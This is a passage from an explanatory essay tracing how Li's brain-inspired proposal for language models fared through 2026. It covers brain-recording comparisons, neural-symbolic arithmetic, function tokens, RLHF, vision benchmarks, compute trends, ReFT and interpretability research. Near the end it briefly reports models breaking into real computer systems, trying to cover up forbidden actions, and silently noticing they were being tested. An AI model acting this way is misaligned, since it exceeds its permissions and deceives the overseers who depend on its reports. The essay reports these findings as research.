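They gave each model the same text and recorded its internal activity. They fitted a linear formula on 80 percent of the material to predict brain activity from model activity, then tested it on the other 20 percent. Because brain recordings are noisy, they also estimated how well an ideal model of an average person could do, and expressed the scores as percentages of that estimate.

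The ceilings were low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a score near 100 percent means that GPT-2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.32 with the actual recordings. GPT-2 predicted nearly everything that the researchers considered predictable, but that was only about a tenth (0.32 squared) of the variation in the signal.

An untrained GPT-2 with random parameters averaged about 51 percent across the three datasets, so a good part of the match came from the architecture. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better (a correlation of 0.44 across the 43 models). Scores on other language tasks, including judgments of grammaticality, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, a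 2024 paper, offers the alternative explanation that training on prediction may simply lead models to discover features useful for many purposes, whether or not the brain is also predicting.

*Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, the overview of a special journal issue, introduces an experiment by Carina Kauf and colleagues on which features of a sentence produce the match between model and brain. They altered the sentences given to the model but kept the brain recordings the same. Removing the content words reduced the match far more than scrambling the word order did. A close match is therefore weak evidence that models and brains handle grammar alike.

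In their 2026 review, Zhang, Chai and colleagues accept that such similarity shows that models represent information relevant to how people process language, but they do not accept it as proof that a model and a brain use the same algorithm. That would take further evidence, such as matching behavior and timing, and experiments that intervene on the system to establish causes. In Marr's terms, the recordings can support a comparison at the function level but do not establish whether the algorithms are the same.

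The recordings give Li's proposal mixed support. The model that matched them best was an ordinary transformer trained only on text, with no Broca or Wernicke module. But the review reports that the lower layers of language models mainly capture features of individual words, while syntactic information is stronger in the middle and upper layers. Training seems to produce a partial division of labor by itself, which suggests that some such division is useful but that designers may not need to build it in.

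### Adding a calculator to a neural network

Li did work on a divided system, but one divided differently. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with three co-authors, combines a neural network with explicit programs. They were inspired by the distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others draw between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They posted the paper four months before the essay appeared, and it came out in 2023 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference.

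One of their examples asks how many yards longer a football player's first field goal was than the second. The passage gives 53 and 24 yards, among other numbers. The system answers in five steps:

1. It labels every number in the text, so that 53 becomes N9 and 24 becomes N10.
2. One part of the system answers in the usual neural way, for instance by marking a stretch of the passage.
3. Another neural network translates the question and passage into a short program, diff(N9, N10).
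4. Ordinary software runs the program and gets 29.
5. A final network chooses which of the answers to give.

Liu and colleagues tested this on DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that often require arithmetic. The F1 scores, the same measure as on SQuAD, show how the two parts complement each other:

| Version | Answers that are numbers | Answers copied from the text | All answers |
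|---|---|---|---|
| Neural answers only | 27.5 | 84.4 | 48.7 |
| Programs only | 83.2 | 5.6 | 54.6 |
| Both | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.0 |

The improvement over other systems was smaller, because those had their own methods for handling numbers. The main competitor scored 81.6 overall. On questions that needed multiplication, division or averages, the new system scored 64.8 and the competitor 8.3, but the test contained only 52 such questions.

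The approach also needed annotators to write programs for about 32,000 training questions. When the competitor learned from these programs too, its score rose to 82.4, so part of the approach's advantage came from the extra labels. Another system, trained on the full dataset of some 77,000 questions without the programs, scored higher still, at 85.9. The approach did not achieve the reduction in training data that Li wanted from the brain-inspired transformer.

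The results were clearer on a set of 722 short arithmetic problems, in which the system judges whether one statement follows from another. It got 92 percent right. Neural networks without programs got 50 percent, and the best earlier method, which used hand-written rules, got 71.5.

The system can still misunderstand a problem. In one example, Melanie picks seven plums and four oranges, and then Sam gives her three plums. One of the programs that the system wrote to check whether she has ten plums subtracted the oranges. The software calculated correctly, but the program was wrong because it relied on a neural network to understand the problem first.

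This paper is a good example of the engineering reply. Kahneman warned that neither System 1 nor System 2 is located in any one part of the brain, but the paper's system doesn't depend on that for its scores. The division had a practical justification, since software is exact at arithmetic and neural networks of the time were not. The Broca and Wernicke proposal has no equally clear reason for where it draws its boundary.

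### Function tokens

Li's work came closer to the distinction between grammar and vocabulary in 2025. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, studied what models do at words such as "the" and "of". Linguists call these function words because they mean little by themselves and mainly connect other words. The paper defines function tokens by frequency alone, as the most frequent tokens that together make up 40 percent of a one-billion-token sample. There are only 122 of them. Most are function words, punctuation marks or digits, but "people", "time" and "said" are also included. All other tokens are content tokens.

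The first experiment used Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", some of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Russia. Over about five million tokens of text, the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76 percent of the features in a middle layer. Common tokens would lead the list even if all tokens worked in the same way, because these ten make up nearly a fifth of ordinary text and a feature counted if a token activated it even once.

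The case studies are more informative. When the researchers asked the model to name the capital of Russia in Chinese, the word "Russia" activated the Russia feature, and later function tokens activated it again. The model normally answers "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. When the researchers activated a "speak Chinese" feature at the line break that ended the prompt, the model gave the same answer in Chinese. When they activated the Russia feature instead, it answered "Russia". When they activated the features for Chinese and the UK together, it gave the Chinese name for the UK.

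These interventions worked in an ordinary transformer and changed the language of an answer separately from its content, which is close to what Li wanted from the two modules. But they are only a few selected examples, and making a model put Mount Fuji in Russia demonstrates control over the model without being a useful application.

For the last experiment, Zhang, Lin and Li trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 627 billion tokens. They sorted the predictions by whether the current token and the next one were function or content tokens. The figures are cross-entropy losses, so lower is better.

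| Current token → next token | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual in training, the larger model's perplexity is about 72 when it predicts a content token after a function token, and about five in the easiest case. Both models learned to predict function tokens early in training and content tokens later. The researchers argue that a model has to gather the relevant context at function tokens because the tokens that follow them are hard to predict.

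The larger model improved most on content tokens, although the four reductions are closer together as a share of the starting loss, at 12 to 17 percent. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* reports that larger models gain mainly on frequent words. Both findings can be true, because that paper counts about 2,500 words as frequent, and a list that long can include many ordinary nouns and verbs.

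*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests more directly whether function tokens help a model keep track of context. Inserting commas at clause boundaries made later predictions deteriorate less over a range of 40 to 80 tokens, and comparable content tokens did not have the same effect. The benefit came from the commas' placement at grammatical boundaries, not their number.

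Zhang, Lin and Li do not mention Broca's area, Wernicke's area or the 2022 essay. They compare models with the brain only in how memories form, so any connection to the earlier proposal is an inference. Models learn something like Li's "linguistic patterns" before most of the vocabulary, which gives the connection some support, though part of the reason may be that there are only 122 function tokens to choose from. The case studies count against a clean separation of grammar and meaning. If a model retrieves "Russia" at a line break or the word "the", then the tokens that carry the grammar also play a large part in retrieving meaning, which a module restricted to grammar could not do.

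## How the outlook fared, 2023 to December 2026

On January 24, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, ACM published an interview in which Li gave a mixed assessment of it. He declined to predict which long-standing problem machine learning would soon make progress on and instead listed hopes, including a mathematical theory of deep learning, systems that are easier to explain and trust, and more efficient methods. The field has since at least partly realized some of these hopes and some of the gains Li expected from a brain-inspired model, though the gains came mostly from other methods.

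### Training on human preferences

OpenAI already had a way to make models easier to control. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which they posted in March 2022, four months before the essay appeared. Their starting point was that GPT-3 continues text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. "Write a letter cancelling the meeting" could be a line from a list of office exercises, in which case a likely continuation is another exercise. They retrained the model in three steps:

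1. People wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and people ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The first model wrote more answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scored attempts in this way is called reinforcement learning.

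The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating each comparison as a matter of probability. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a person prefers } A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and when the scores differ by 2, the higher-scored option has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

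The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. On prompts like those from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably, though Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it still made simple mistakes.

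All the InstructGPT models used GPT-3's architecture, so the improvement came from training, not from separate modules for meaning and expression. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. The experiment did not include Li's modules, so it doesn't prove that they would fail. Preference is also an imprecise measure of control, because people may prefer an answer for its tone. Users still cannot control meaning separately from expression.

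### Models that see, unreliably

Li said in the interview that multimodal models would progress further "in the near future", and they did. But even the leading models still make mistakes about pictures that most people would find easy to interpret.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected such mistakes systematically. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that was simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd for getting it wrong. At least one of five current models also had to answer that question wrongly at least once in four tries. In one example, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

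| What counts as success | Five best of 18 models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one right answer within a family, over several tries | 100% |
| Consistently right answers across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Much of the drop in the last row comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, meets that requirement $0.97^4$, or 88.5 percent, of the time. People would lose points under that rule too. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a company that wants to automate a task and let it run unchecked. Some models did far worse. One had a consistency score of 18.6 percent, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

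Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many picture questions the test contains, and the researchers chose questions that a model had answered wrongly, so the test does not represent everyday use. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which is better evidence of a specific weakness.

In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap. Its 85 problems require examining an image bit by bit, for example to count its separate regions, and only exact answers earn credit. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 solved three problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but in November *HumanSightBench* (2026) again found consistent weaknesses,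 using 2,876 questions that people find easy.

These tests measure how well models see, so they don't settle Li's further claim that training on images would make a model more powerful.

### Less computation, but not less text

Li hoped that models would need both less computation and less data. Progress on computation has been fast, though hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then related a model's capability $C$ to the number of arithmetic operations in its training, $F$:

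$$C=k\log F+b.$$

Here $k$ is the gain from more computation and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. To estimate $k$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

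$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6.$$

The values of $k$ differed considerably across the three families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. Over four years, a factor of 6 a year compounds to about 1,300, and a factor of 50 to over 6 million. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, but they had too little data to check this. The central estimate broadly agrees with earlier work, so a large gain seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

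A method that saves computation can require more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as their earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it performed better. This counts as an improvement in methods in Ho and colleagues' terms.

Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Even one trillion is 10,000 times the roughly 100 million words a twelve-year-old has heard. By that measure, leading models have moved further from human sample efficiency since GPT-3.

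In the yearly BabyLM contest, entrants instead train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that, on the contest's tests, the winning entries in the first round in 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover grammar and the understanding of short texts, which is far less than people ask of a chatbot. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

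Michael Hu and colleagues found that entries in the second round, in 2024, tended to score higher the more computation they used, so at least part of the reduction in data depended on extra computation. They also found that no entry in the track for images and text beat the organizers' baseline models, which casts some doubt on the idea that pictures can make up for a shortage of words.

Methods based on child development have not reliably improved language models either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to produce a communicative model. Li proposed imitating the division of labor in an adult brain, so this result does not test that proposal, but it is a reason to doubt that resemblance to humans brings efficiency by itself.

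### Rewards for right answers

In the interview, Li mentioned reinforcement learning only in passing, as something researchers sometimes combine with deep learning. The technique soon changed what language models could do in mathematics. Li was last author on an early example, *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on school-level problems such as calculating how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour.

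The usual approach was to fine-tune a model on worked solutions, known as chains of thought. Most training sets have only one solution per question. For Weng, it converts 50 minutes into 5/6 of an hour and multiplies by 12. A model could equally well work out that she earns 20 cents a minute and multiply by 50, but fine-tuning on the first solution gives it no credit for the second. ReFT lets the model find its own solutions:

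1. Fine-tune the model on worked solutions for a few passes, so that it can solve some problems.
2. Have it write a new solution to each training question.
3. Extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. On questions with numerical answers, a wrong number earns 0.1, and a solution with no usable answer earns 0.
4. Adjust the model to make well-rewarded solutions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, then repeat.

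The total reward also includes a penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The KL term measures how far the predictions of the current model $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_0$, the model after step 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward odd outputs that happen to earn rewards. Unlike InstructGPT, ReFT needs no reward model, because a simple program can check whether two answers match.

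Luong and colleagues tried two models with about 7 billion parameters each, on three sets of problems. They also tested a simpler method that lets the model write new solutions but learns only from the correct ones. All the methods used the same training questions. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

| Model and form of solution | Fine-tuning | Learning from correct solutions only | ReFT |
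|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, in words | 51.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Galactica, as a program | 64.5 | 66.3 | 71.2 |
| Code Llama, in words | 52.6 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Code Llama, as a program | 68.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

ReFT had the best score in every row, though only barely in the first. Having the model write its solution as a program, which ordinary software then runs, helped even more than ReFT. Code Llama gained about 7 points from ReFT and 15 or 16 from programs. Li's earlier system for arithmetic divided the work in the same way.

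The method was weakest on multiple-choice questions. With solutions written in words, Galactica scored 58.1 percent on them both before and after the method was applied. A model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward, and Luong and colleagues suspected that this caused the poor result.

From late 2024, OpenAI and other companies used reinforcement learning on a far larger scale to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They estimate that the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled, from 0.35 units to 0.69, but they date the change to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model. Their method also found a change in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so the timing is weak evidence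 about the cause.

The results in mathematics are much stronger evidence of what models can now do. In 2020, GPT-3 could not reliably add five-digit numbers. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from 2026. One is progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AI helped to make this progress, and a computer has checked the work. The other is a reported formalization, in the language of the proof checker Lean, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof checker goes through every step, so faulty reasoning cannot earn credit by reaching a correct conclusion, as it could in ReFT's multiple-choice questions.

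### The missing theory

Li's first hope for machine learning was a mathematical theory that would explain precisely how deep learning works and guide its development. No theory of that scope exists yet. Formulas like Ho and colleagues' describe how capability rises with computation but don't explain why it does.

Interpretability research examines more directly what goes on inside trained networks. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and working out how they produce its behavior. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried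 to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One method from this research translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. The first turns a vector of internal activity into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model had registered, but did not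 mention, that it was being tested. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Some researchers still hope for a full account. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Part of that evidence was a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that most neurons in today's largest language models are understandable too, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a catalogue of what neurons do would not be the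 theory that Li wanted, which would also have to explain how to build better networks.

### From language models to agents

Li's own picture has changed as well. *A General Framework of AI Agents* (2026) is about systems that carry out tasks, either with software on a computer or phone or, as robots, in the physical world. In the Chinese abstract, Li lists six components:

- a multimodal large language model, which does the reasoning
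- tools, such as a search engine
- a memory
- an encoder, which converts images and other data into a form that the model can use
- a decoder, which produces such data as output
- an action decoder, which converts the model's output into actions

Li says that developers build such agents through reinforcement learning. PaSa, an academic search agent that Li helped to develop, shows how this training can improve results. It decides when to search, which papers to read and which of their references to follow. ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* page reports that a version with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on 35,000 artificial queries, found 30 percent more of the relevant papers than the same system running on GPT-4o without such training.

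The framework paper also proposes research directions, including memory, which Li's colleagues have pursued. Lin (2025), a frequent co-author of Li's, described in the talk *The Framework and Mechanism of AI Agents* an agent that builds a long-term memory from a continuous stream of images and sound. Such a stream contains far more than any agent can store. In May 2026 ByteDance Seed presented TaskMem, which first learns to record events accurately and then, once in use, learns from its recent tasks which events are worth recording. It improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percent on three tests in which the agent answered questions about videos from memory alone.

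Li still likens the way AI agents process information to the way the brain does. In the interview, Li drew on the brain for ideas about a model that nobody had built. In the 2026 paper, Li generalizes from existing agents and then relates the result to the brain. Images remain central, and the tools extend the approach of Li's arithmetic system. The language model is no longer split. A single model handles both meaning and wording, and none of the six components corresponds to Broca's or Wernicke's area. Li had proposed the split partly so that models could learn from less data, but does not list this among the new framework's key features.
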